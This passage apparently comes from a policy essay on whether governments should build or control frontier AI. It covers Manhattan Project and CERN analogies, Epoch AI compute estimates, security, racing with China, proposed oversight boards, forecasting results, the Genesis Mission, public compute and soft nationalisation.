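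Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, explains in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that a DX rating would give the government priority over other buyers for every chip and electrical transformer it needed, but would not let it seize anyone's property. He found the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" nowhere in the Commission's report of nearly 800 pages except in the proposal itself, and suspected that someone had added the proposal to test public reaction. The Commission did not explain whether the companies would merge, who would choose between their technical approaches, whether their foreign staff could take part or whether the military would release the result.

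Some people like the scale of the idea but not the military model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, prefer the model of the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian. Their programme would help small businesses and schools use AI, fund technical approaches that companies neglect, pay for safety research, build national data sets and expand the electricity supply. Most of this is not frontier model development, so the programme could go ahead while companies continued to build the models.

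In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposes a project modelled on the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. The government would set targets and tests, coordinate computing power, protect the laboratories from spies and fund a few speculative projects. Warp Speed succeeded partly because the government promised to buy vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, so companies could build factories early without taking on all the financial risk. Frontier AI companies already have customers and investors willing to take that risk, so advance purchases would be more useful for safety tools that any rival could copy.

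Belfield would include other countries. His model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and a group of allies. Allies that pay more get more of the technology and earlier deliveries. He puts the aircraft's initial cost at $400 billion, comparable to that of a computing cluster for a run of 10^29 operations, and acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overruns. Besides money, allies would bring parts of the chip supply chain, since a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of the chips.

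Those allies would have reason to ask for firm guarantees. In 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their countries' atomic work and not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Three years later Congress passed a law that ended the sharing, and Britain had to develop its own bomb. The United States also expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defences.

A CERN for AI would be a joint laboratory that its member states fund and govern. It appeals most to countries that cannot reach the frontier alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts every country except the United States and China in that group. Belfield reports that in 2024 the European Commission was considering CERN-inspired proposals to spend about €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. Even that would be perhaps half of what Anthropic alone now spends on compute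 and infrastructure in a year, judging by its third quarter of 2026. Belfield also thinks the comparison with CERN fails on security. Rival states would have reason to steal a frontier model, whereas their physicists can share a collider because its results have little military use.

### What counts as finished

The Manhattan Project had a defined end product, an atomic bomb. By 1941 physicists had good reason to think one was possible, and when they exploded one in July 1945, they knew they had succeeded. The government was the only customer, and the bomb had one use. Apollo had an equally definite goal, to land a person on the Moon and bring them back before 1970.

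Frontier AI has no such end point. A leading model loses its lead within months, and its owner can use it for almost anything. Ball compares AI to electricity and computers, which modern armies need but which no single secret project produced. The Commission's definition of AGI would be hard to test, because it covers every mental task.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, propose a milestone that is easier to check. AIR-10 is an AI system that makes leading teams' research on algorithms go ten times as fast. In principle, some teams could work for ten weeks without any AI newer than 2022 while others worked for one week with the new system, and judges could compare the results without knowing which teams had used it. Laye suggests AIR-10 as the target for his programme. But a system that passed would mainly be useful for building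 its successor, so the government would have little reason to declare the programme complete.

The Manhattan Project also had no private competitors to absorb, so Groves could build an industry from nothing. A government that merged today's AI companies would take over businesses with many customers, and would have to decide how many chips to divert from serving them.

Both cases involve enormous plants, scarce materials and the fear that a rival will get there first. Groves had an "AAA" priority for materials that worked much like a DX rating. These similarities are more relevant to paying for and supplying a large project than to running one whose product keeps changing.

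### Epoch AI's estimate

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated the largest training run such a project could manage. They defined it as a project that the US government starts, that combines private companies' AI resources, and whose spending on compute reaches about the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They assumed money and political support would be available and focused on chips and power.

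At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product, which would be about $122 billion a year in the 2025 economy. NASA's spending peaked during Apollo at 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. Government spending on this scale looks less exceptional now, since Anthropic's share sales in November 2026 raised nearly $122 billion.

For the first version of their estimate, Berg and Ho supposed that the government spent $244 billion a year for three years. They put 80 per cent of it into hardware, and assumed that chips would do 30 per cent more work per dollar each year. That is equivalent to buying about $780 billion of chips at first-year prices (0.8 × 244 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69)). Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second, and twice as many if the chips store numbers in the less precise FP8 format. If a run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, and the chips average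 40 per cent of their maximum speed, the total is:

C ≈ (7.8 × 10^11) × (2.2 × 10^10) × 2 × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29

Some of these assumptions are generous. The Apertus team averaged about 30 per cent of maximum speed and had to give up on FP8.

In the second version, Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and supposed that one project had most of the resulting American chips. They expected about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and estimated that the training run would use around 3 × 10^29 operations. (The speed and precision assumed in the first version would give about 1.9 × 10^29.) Their headline figure is 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4.

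They did not expect the electricity supply to prevent this. They calculated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could direct power and equipment to the project under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its orders ahead of other customers'. It could also take electricity from existing plants near a large data centre.

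The power figure now looks too low. It works out at about 270 watts per H100-equivalent, while Epoch AI's later figures for OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025 work out at about 1,100. Even if efficiency improved for two more years at the 40 per cent a year that Berg and Ho assume, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 15 gigawatts. The project could spread the run over several sites, but would then have to move large amounts of data between them.

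Time is a bigger problem. The first version of the estimate depends on three years of spending, and by December 2026 the US government had neither spent that money nor pooled the chips that companies had bought for themselves, though it could still pool them. Berg and Ho also warned that engineers usually work up to a very large run through a series of smaller ones, which takes time however much money they have.

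### What the extra compute would buy

A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be 2,000 times the upper limit of 10^26 that Anthropic gives for most of its 2026 models, and about 210 times the highest outside estimate for any model, which is for GPT-6 Astra.

Finding enough text would be difficult. At DeepMind's ratio of about twenty training tokens per parameter, the rule C ≈ 6ND gives a model with about 41 trillion parameters trained on 820 trillion tokens, more than fifty times as many as Apertus used. Berg and Ho left data out of their calculation. In practice, a project would probably use much of the compute for synthetic text or reinforcement learning.

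The value of a larger run also depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Kaplan attributes most recent gains at the frontier to better algorithms. A simple measure of a model's "effective compute" multiplies the number of operations by the efficiency of the algorithms. If efficiency rises by a factor g each year, then multiplying the compute by k is equivalent to ln k / ln g years of algorithmic progress.

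Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the companies' resources would alone give the largest project four to five times as much compute. A 4.5-fold increase is equivalent to about sixteen months of algorithmic progress if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or about eight months if they become ten times as efficient. The 2,000-fold increase would be equivalent to about seven years at the slower rate and just over three at the faster one, although the companies' own training runs would also have grown by the time a government project was ready.

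Suppose separate companies would have made algorithms ten times as efficient each year, but the merged project made them only five times as efficient. By the same arithmetic, its slower progress would cancel the benefit of 4.5 times as much compute after a little over two years. The advantage of a merger therefore depends heavily on whether it would help or hinder the search for better methods.

A merged project could help because researchers could share ideas that companies now keep secret and stop repeating each other's failed experiments. The pooled chips might also be more useful for experiments than for one giant training run, just as OpenAI already spends most of its research compute on work other than final training runs. But if the merged project's leaders dismiss a good idea, there will be no rival company where someone else can try it.

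### Protection against theft

Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of theft alone is almost enough to justify a government project. A country that stole a model's weights would get the finished model just by copying a file, and any precautions the original builder had taken would no longer matter. He doubts that companies can keep out Chinese intelligence without government vetting, constant monitoring and secure buildings. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, has defined five levels of security for model weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not the most capable states.

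This is a good argument for government help with security, but as Laye also argues, the government can help without owning or commanding the project. Governments also lose secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was close to a copy. The Soviet Union still needed years to build its own reactors, whereas a country with enough chips could run stolen weights at once. A merger would also gather every company's methods in one place, where a single spy might reach all of them.

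Strict secrecy would also harm the project itself. Many researchers at American AI companies are not US citizens, and some would not get security clearance. Chessen and Martell add that the basic methods have been spreading around the world since 2017, so restricting access to them now would probably slow American work more than foreign work.

### Racing at home and abroad

OpenAI's safety policy allows weaker safeguards if a rival's are weak, but a single project would have no domestic rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that such a project could set one standard for when to stop, and no competitor would gain by ignoring it. But the government would have to keep other companies from training frontier models, or the project would be one more competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the government might do this by using the Defense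 Production Act to take most of the necessary chips, though lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this.

But a single project could worsen the race with other countries. The Commission described its proposed programme as "racing to and acquiring" AGI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that a state that feared permanent domination would have reason to sabotage such a project, first through hacking and if necessary by attacking its data centres. One huge site would be an easier target than many companies' scattered ones. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite the same paper in warning that confident predictions of an American project could lead other countries to start one.

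Aschenbrenner answers that the race will happen anyway, and that the safest course is to get far enough ahead to be able to slow down. That requires a lead of months or years, and a way to measure it. Chessen and Martell doubt that a centralised contest would favour the United States, because China is very good at building power stations quickly. Ball quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought in 2024 that China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months if it decided to concentrate its chips.

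Chessen and Martell hope that a peaceful, scientific programme would alarm China less. Apollo is a mixed precedent, because President Kennedy chose the Moon landing largely to beat the Soviet Union, but the contest did produce public achievements rather than threats. Belfield thinks that an allied project would seem less adversarial than a purely American one, since several governments would have to agree to any misuse. China might still see it as adversarial if the allies also controlled most of the world's advanced chip production.

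### Legitimacy and concentrated power

Aschenbrenner compares private control of extremely capable AI to giving company bosses their own nuclear weapons. Democracies put elected governments in charge of armies, and their courts, laws and habits of restraint have long limited the abuse of military power. Company safeguards have a shorter and worse record. OpenAI's board, for example, lost its confrontation with Altman in five days.

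The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than he suggests. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the US President can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and some members of Congress have tried to limit it. Gibbons has the same worry about the heads of AI companies, who decide when to release models that others could use to cause great harm. If a project moved that decision from Altman or Amodei to the President, one person would still make it, though that person would be elected.

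The Manhattan Project was also a poor example of democratic control. Most of Congress did not know what it was paying for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became President. Aschenbrenner recognises the problem and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. But he notes in a footnote that the head of a private laboratory could seize power without the cooperation of employees, because AI would by then be doing most of their work. This weakens his own argument, because a government would have much the same advantage. Soldiers and civil servants who refuse unlawful orders are an important check on a government, and AI could replace many of them.

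Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities:

| Quality | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

These rankings are one researcher's judgements, which he presents as a contribution to a debate. He ranks a national project first only on security, and behind private companies on all three qualities that concern conflict and abuse of power.

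### Safeguards inside a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development, but asks how to make a central project less dangerous. Her main proposal is a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions would be legally binding. Congress would give the board authority to approve or forbid the training of new models. The technical team would have to present evidence that it was safe to continue at each of four stages: before training began, after pretraining, before staff used the model internally and before the model received any new powers. The board would need a large majority to approve.

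Anyone on the technical staff could stop a training run. A designated colleague would carry out the instruction, and more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. Toyota's factories similarly let any worker stop the production line. Staff would have to justify a pause within about an hour, to limit sabotage by people pretending to be worried about safety. The President could also order an immediate halt.

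The project would also send urgent reports of dangerous AI abilities to the President and the board at the same time, through a system like the one US intelligence agencies have used since 1959 for threats to national security. Employees could challenge a decision anonymously through a representative, as some can at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Separate groups would audit the project, estimate the risk of catastrophe, follow rival countries' progress and develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement. The board would also limit how far AI systems could take over the research.

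Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses would probably be necessary, because nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for systems much more capable than today's. A government in a race would find those pauses hard to accept. The board's independence would depend on whether a President who disagreed could dismiss its members, and on whether Congress would defend them when intelligence reports showed China catching up. The board would have one advantage over OpenAI's directors in 2023, because a dismissed project leader could not threaten to take the whole staff to Microsoft if the government had closed off the alternatives to the project.

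### Competition, pay and procurement

A single project could still try several methods. The Manhattan Project tried several ways of enriching uranium and also made plutonium, because nobody knew which would work. But it had the resources to support rival methods at once, and a bomb needed only one of them to succeed. Japan's fifth-generation computer programme kept to a mistaken plan for ten years, which shows the risk of letting officials choose the direction of a whole field. Today a company with a wrong idea loses customers to another company. A merged project would need an internal substitute for this competition, such as separate teams with their own budgets.

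Government pay would make a state laboratory hard to staff. Ordinary federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000 a year, and special exemptions allow only somewhat more. Los Alamos avoided such limits by putting its staff on a university's payroll, and a modern project could similarly employ people through companies. The government would then pay company salaries, and staff would still hold company shares whose value depended on selling products. Some employees might refuse to work for the military whatever the pay. Participants in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's forecasting workshop thought people could resign in protest or move to a foreign competitor if the government took over their company.

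The steps that slow government procurement also protect taxpayers. Congress normally approves spending a year at a time, agencies invite competing bids, and losing bidders can appeal. The Commission's multi-year contracts and DX rating would remove some of these checks along with some of the delay, and contractors with guaranteed work have less reason to control costs. The F-35 programme overran despite having a clear specification, which a frontier model would not have.

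### The dispute in 2026

Nationalisation used to be a fringe subject in the United States, but by mid-2026 politicians in both parties were considering some version of it. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. Trump administration officials held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about public stakes or a share of profits, according to reports summarised in Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026).

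Thierer, who works for this free-market think tank, opposes both what he calls "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, which includes public stakes and profit-sharing. He thinks people find out which ideas work when many firms can try them, and that officials with a stake in some of the firms would start to favour them. He also fears for free speech, because AI systems increasingly handle information. He would rather deal with the harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

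His argument about discovery is strongest where many firms can compete. It is weaker at the frontier, where only a few companies can afford to take part and they buy many of their chips from the same supplier. He also groups together policies with very different effects. For example, if the government bought half of Anthropic's ordinary shares, it would receive half the dividends on them but would not control the company, because the founders could still outvote it on nearly everything.

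In October, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argued the opposite case from the left in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy billionaires. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and still works on AI. He also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block models capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to cause any lesser harm. That seems unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release need not stop people from suing a company over smaller harms.

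Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman clarified that he wanted the owners to receive nothing. Some readers had thought of France, which paid large sums for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. He thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act, but the legal obstacles are formidable. The Constitution requires fair payment when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Ackerman also objects that the companies are becoming part of the security state. Under nationalisation the same state would own their models, so the result would depend heavily on who was in power.

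Khanna (2026) rejects nationalisation in *Who should own AI?*, a reply to two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who had argued for nationalising parts of the industry. He would instead have the state act as a referee and provide controlled settings for testing new tools. A referee can set safety rules, but this would not help a country that has no frontier company to regulate.

### How likely is a government project?

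Anderson-Samways and Delaney, of the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, held a three-hour online workshop to estimate how likely a US government project was. The participants were six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts had worked in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and the government divisions of AI companies.

Participants first made their own estimates. They then read each other's reasons, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator and made final estimates. This method, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), does not require people to agree. The organisers reported the average of the individual answers.

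The question was conditional. If someone in the United States builds the first AIR-10 system by the end of 2035, what is the chance that a government-led project builds it? To count, the government had to decide when training started and stopped, and also had to acquire the finished model. The average answer was 34 per cent, with an average 90 per cent interval of 11 to 61 per cent. Experts averaged 40 per cent and forecasters 28. (The interval is the range in which participants expected a perfectly rational and fully informed forecaster's answer to fall.)

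The participants divided the 34 per cent between five kinds of project:

| Form of project | Chance |
|---|---|
| Government-led group of several laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalised during the project | 4% |
| Company legally compelled to build the system | 3% |

They favoured a group of laboratories partly because the government would not have to choose one over the others. Government laboratories scored low because they were far behind in chips and especially staff. Competition with China was the main reason to expect a project. The main reasons to doubt there would be one were the government's preference for private business and the speed of AI progress, since AI might reach AIR-10 before officials had organised anything.

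The participants saw a 46 per cent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government project if there were one. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly a 16 per cent chance that the first AIR-10 system would come from a project under military or intelligence control. Those who expected military control pointed to the Pentagon's large budget and to national security as the likely motive. Others thought the Energy Department more suitable because it already runs supercomputers and national laboratories.

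The historical data suggested higher estimates. The organisers had collected 35 American innovations in five overlapping groups. Government projects had produced 78 per cent of the megaprojects but only 23 per cent of the AI developments. Giving every group equal weight produced an estimate of 59 per cent for AIR-10. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts slightly after seeing the data, and their first answers closely predicted their final ones. The data could not show how similar AI is to a dam or a Moon landing, which is a matter of judgement.

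A one in three chance supports neither Laye's claim that the workshop confirmed a new Manhattan Project was not feasible nor Aschenbrenner's view that a project is inevitable. Aschenbrenner's version, a merger under government direction, is close to the form the participants thought most likely, though. Eleven people at one session can't give a precise probability, and they met before the arguments over public ownership in 2026. The definition was also narrow, excluding cases where a government took control of a model after a company had finished it, or could stop a company's training run but never did.

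## What governments have done so far

No government has yet merged its country's AI companies or built a frontier model of its own. Most have tried to get what they want from frontier AI at lower cost, by forming partnerships with the companies, paying for computers that academics can use, and increasingly telling companies what they may release.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science, by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but building a frontier model is not among its goals. The Department of Energy leads the mission through its 17 national laboratories. The order told the department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, then use it to train scientific models and create AI agents, which are programs that can plan and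 carry out long tasks. The aim is to double the productivity of American research in ten years. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a paper from the Washington think tank IFP, points out that the Manhattan Project had only one goal, while Genesis has 26 challenges, from fusion power to digitising old nuclear records.

The order did not commit any funding, as AIP, the American Institute of Physics, noted at the time. Officials have announced a series of large sums since then:

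| Announced | Amount | Who provides it | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | Energy Department | Data, models and computing, including some older programmes |
| March 2026 | $293 million | Energy Department | Research projects chosen by competition |
| July 2026 | Over $800 million | Companies and other partners | Computing, access to models, expertise and some cash |
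| July 2026 | Over $5 billion | More than 15 federal agencies | Research awards and other commitments |
| November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Industry | Computing, access to models and tokens |

The rows probably overlap, and some of the money has not been provided yet. The largest figure comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). It seems to include planned funding, since the Defense Department expected to provide over $1.3 billion in the 2027 fiscal year, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). Even if every agency provides all the money it promised, the total will be about half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

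The partnerships began with memorandums of understanding, which state an intention to cooperate and are not normally binding. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, but not Meta or any university. Some signatories already had projects with the department, while others had only expressed interest.

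The department later set up a consortium whose members are expected to contribute computing power, tokens or expertise. In return, they get access to the department's data, scientists and equipment, according to IFP. The consortium had about 70 members by November 2026, Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Their contributions probably cost them less than the announced totals. Google's $40 million, for example, consists of AI tokens and cloud credits. If Google counted these at the prices it charges customers, they cost less than $40 million to provide. Scientists who get used to Google's tools may also pay for them later.

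The first 278 research projects, announced in July, involved 142 universities, 157 companies and 16 of the 17 laboratories. Many of the projects are small. The Department of Energy offered "Phase I" teams less than $1 million each, for six to nine months, to show that their ideas were promising. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), new awards brought the first-year total to 297, and 12 larger projects received $159 million between them. One of these larger teams is building a computer model of a fusion device, and another wants AI to design and run particle accelerators.

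In this partnership the government supplies scientific data, rare equipment, expert staff and some money. It receives research tools and, if the projects work, discoveries. Officials choose the problems, but the companies keep control of the general-purpose models. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a factsheet from April 2026, describes the agents as "built atop the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry". The laboratories adapt those models and train narrower ones on data from their own simulations and experiments. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs Genesis, told a House committee that some of the programme's models would be open-weight and others classified, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*.

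This dependence can cause problems for science. A company can raise its prices, retire a model or replace it with one that behaves differently, and a physicist who wants to repeat an analysis in five years may find that the model is no longer available.

### Genesis-Science-1

The department is trying to reduce that dependence with open-weight models, which the laboratories can keep and run themselves. In May 2026 it chose Reflection AI, an American start-up, to supply models that the laboratories could customise. In return, Reflection can use the department's computers. Axios reported in *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) that the company had not yet released a frontier open-weight model but planned to that year.

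In August the department announced its own model, Genesis-Science-1, but Arcee AI, a small American company, is doing most of the building. Arcee's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes the division of work. The company will find the chips, prepare the data and train the model from pretraining onwards. The national laboratories will supply documents, code and data, choose typical research tasks, and judge the results.

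The model will practise in "workbenches" that imitate real research, with old Fortran programs, half-finished simulations and conflicting logs. It is meant to take a piece of work from plan to report, recover when a tool fails, and leave a record that another researcher can check. People will still approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources.

Arcee and the Department of Energy do not appear to have released Genesis-Science-1 by early December 2026. The first outside contributions for its later training were not due until 14 September, and the Department of Energy (2026) expected further deadlines every three months. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* promises the weights, a technical report and some of the workbenches, but not the full training data, so the model will probably be less open than Apertus. Any laboratory will still be able to keep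 one version for years and run it on its own network, which is most of what the department wants from open weights.

Neither partner has published the model's planned size. Arcee's largest earlier model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion of them on each token, and Arcee trained it on about 17 trillion tokens. The rule C ≈ 6ND puts its training compute at about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the figure for Apertus and about one seventy-fifth of 10^26. A model on that scale could be very useful to scientists but would be far from the frontier.

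### The dispute over Genesis's money

Congress has given Genesis little dedicated money. "We are limited by funding," Gil told Wilkinson. According to IFP, most of the Energy Department's share comes from its regular annual budget. A 2025 tax and spending law added $150 million for civilian science and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. For 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office that would support Genesis, but both chambers rejected it. A Senate committee's draft would allow at most about $468 million for related work.

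Some scientists think the programme takes its money from other research. One critic is Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who worked at a national laboratory's computing centre before joining Microsoft. He notes that the first $320 million included $79 million for SciDAC, which has paid for scientific software since 2001, and $16 million for an even older fusion experiment. As he understands it, the department funded the $293 million competition by taking money from its research offices, relabelling it and letting the offices compete to get it back.

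These two complaints have different consequences. If officials only renamed existing projects, physicists lose nothing, but Genesis is smaller than it looks. If officials moved money to new projects, Genesis is a real new effort, but others have less money. Scientists who win that money back must also accept new conditions, because the competition in effect required a company as a partner.

In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed the reports of diverted research funds. But the department's Office of Science has about $8 billion a year, and without a large increase its new AI projects must displace other work. A longtime observer told the journalist Adrian Cho in late 2025, "We can't abandon the rest of science." The department would have to publish each field's funding before and after Genesis, including any money regained through the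 program, to show how much each field has lost.

The worry is more serious because overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027, as the White House's senior science adviser acknowledged to Congress on the day of the $5 billion announcement (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The administration also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's (NSF) budget from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. In Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, welcomed the $293 million but pointed out that the NSF had paid for decades of the research behind today's AI.

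### Public computers for academics

The NSF also runs the main American scheme for giving academics AI computing, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). A federal task force proposed in 2023 that the government spend $2.6 billion on it over six years. The NSF started a pilot in January 2024, and other agencies, along with companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, lent much of the computing. The pilot had helped more than 400 research teams by the summer of 2025, when the NSF offered up to $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. Even the task force's full plan, at an average of about $430 million a year, would cover only four days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

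European governments have mostly bought supercomputers. The European Union and its member states share the cost through a body called EuroHPC, which by October 2025 had chosen 19 "AI factories", centres that offer computing time and technical help to researchers and young companies. Britain and Switzerland have their own supercomputers. The table compares some of these European machines, and one of the new Genesis computers, with the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

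| Computer | Location | AI chips | Approximate H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | 24,000 | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Equinox (announced) | United States | 10,000 | 23,000 | 1.3% |
| Alps | Switzerland | 10,752 | 11,000 | 0.6% |
| Isambard-AI | Britain | 5,448 | 5,400 | 0.3% |

These computers are more capable than one would expect from the percentages. A European public body owns JUPITER. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, it could finish a single run of 10^26 operations, Anthropic's upper limit for most of its 2026 models, in a little over six months. But nobody else could use JUPITER during that time, and the public body does not have enough chips for the experiments that would make the run worthwhile.

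Larger machines are planned. Nvidia and Oracle have announced Solstice, a computer for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago with 100,000 chips of the kind in Equinox. In 2025 the European Commission announced a plan for up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, though private investors would pay most of the cost and would presumably want to use much of the capacity.

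Under these schemes, the state supplies computing time and engineers to help users. It receives published research and trained people, but usually no model of its own. Committees decide who gets computing time, and the users, who are sometimes companies, keep control of what they make. Mistral, now France's best-known AI developer, used EuroHPC's Leonardo supercomputer in Italy while building its first model in 2023. The public helped a European competitor get started, which was one of the aims, but had no say in what the company built afterwards.

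### The argument over public AI

Some people want governments to go further and own the models as well as the computers. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal made this case in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. By public AI they mean that the government would own and run some of the data centres, data sets and models, and would regulate private AI companies somewhat as it regulates railways or electricity suppliers.

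They give several reasons. A government with its own models would not depend on a contractor whose owner might disagree with its policies. Public employees who build AI would be better at judging what companies offer to sell. Companies might charge less if they faced a public alternative. Public employees could also work on veterans' benefits or food insecurity without having to earn a return.

Lockwood wrote an exasperated reply, *A critique of the call for public AI*. His main objection is that the "more affordable mission-driven staff" Sitaraman and Pascal hoped for do not exist in AI. He argues that a government will lose more AI experts to industry than it gains until it offers not only competitive pay but also a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers.

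Lockwood's other main objection is about pace. He writes in his working notes that scientists can tolerate a supercomputer arriving six or twelve months late, whereas in AI people make fortunes on lead times of a few months. He adds that governments consider a 50-megawatt data centre large, but industry does not. OpenAI had 38 times that capacity at the end of 2025. Budgets also swing from year to year, making it harder to keep partners and staff.

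Lockwood worked in the industry he was defending, but much of the evidence supports him. The pay gap is enormous at the top, the NSF's proposed cut is far larger than the 8 per cent swing he complained about, and BLOOM's plan was out of date within a month. His criticism is weaker against less ambitious projects. The Swiss supercomputing centre had the engineers to keep thousands of chips running for months, and Apertus did not need to beat GPT to be useful to a canton with confidential documents. Lockwood sees a role for governments in AI for science and in safety and security. He suggests they plan for constant turnover and use sabbaticals and joint appointments, so people can move between the laboratories and industry without leaving for good.

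Lockwood also defends partnership as an alternative to public ownership. Private contractors have run government laboratories such as Oak Ridge for decades, and the Energy Department and the NSF have built national supercomputers without making their own chips. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the state must own every part of the system, but a weaker one to the worry about depending on private companies. Lockwood asks when a major technology company has ever withheld an important product over a political disagreement with the government. Google came close in 2018, when it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after employees protested. The Pentagon found other suppliers, which would be harder if only two or three companies had models good enough for the job.

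### Control without ownership

A government that worries about dependence can also use the law to control an AI company without owning it. Some writers call this soft nationalisation, using the term more narrowly than Thierer does. The reasoning is that governments care about only some of a company's decisions. They care who can use a dangerous model, whether spies could steal it and whether their own armed forces can have it, but much less about subscription prices. Officials can use existing powers to influence the decisions they care about and leave the rest of the business alone.

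Governments would probably start with mild measures, such as voluntary tests, and tighten their control as models became more worrying. They might next put conditions in contracts, require better security, vet staff and restrict foreign customers, and finally demand the right to approve each release or training run. They would take ownership only as a last resort, because of its enormous cost and legal risks.

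One objection is that gradual government control only postpones nationalisation. If officials approved every training run, vetted every researcher and decided every release, they would have almost everything that ownership offers except the profits. A government frightened enough to do all that might also overcome the legal and financial obstacles to a takeover. Still, gradual control could last for years, and companies may build the most important models during that time.

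The United States took several of these steps in 2026. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes the result as de facto licensing.

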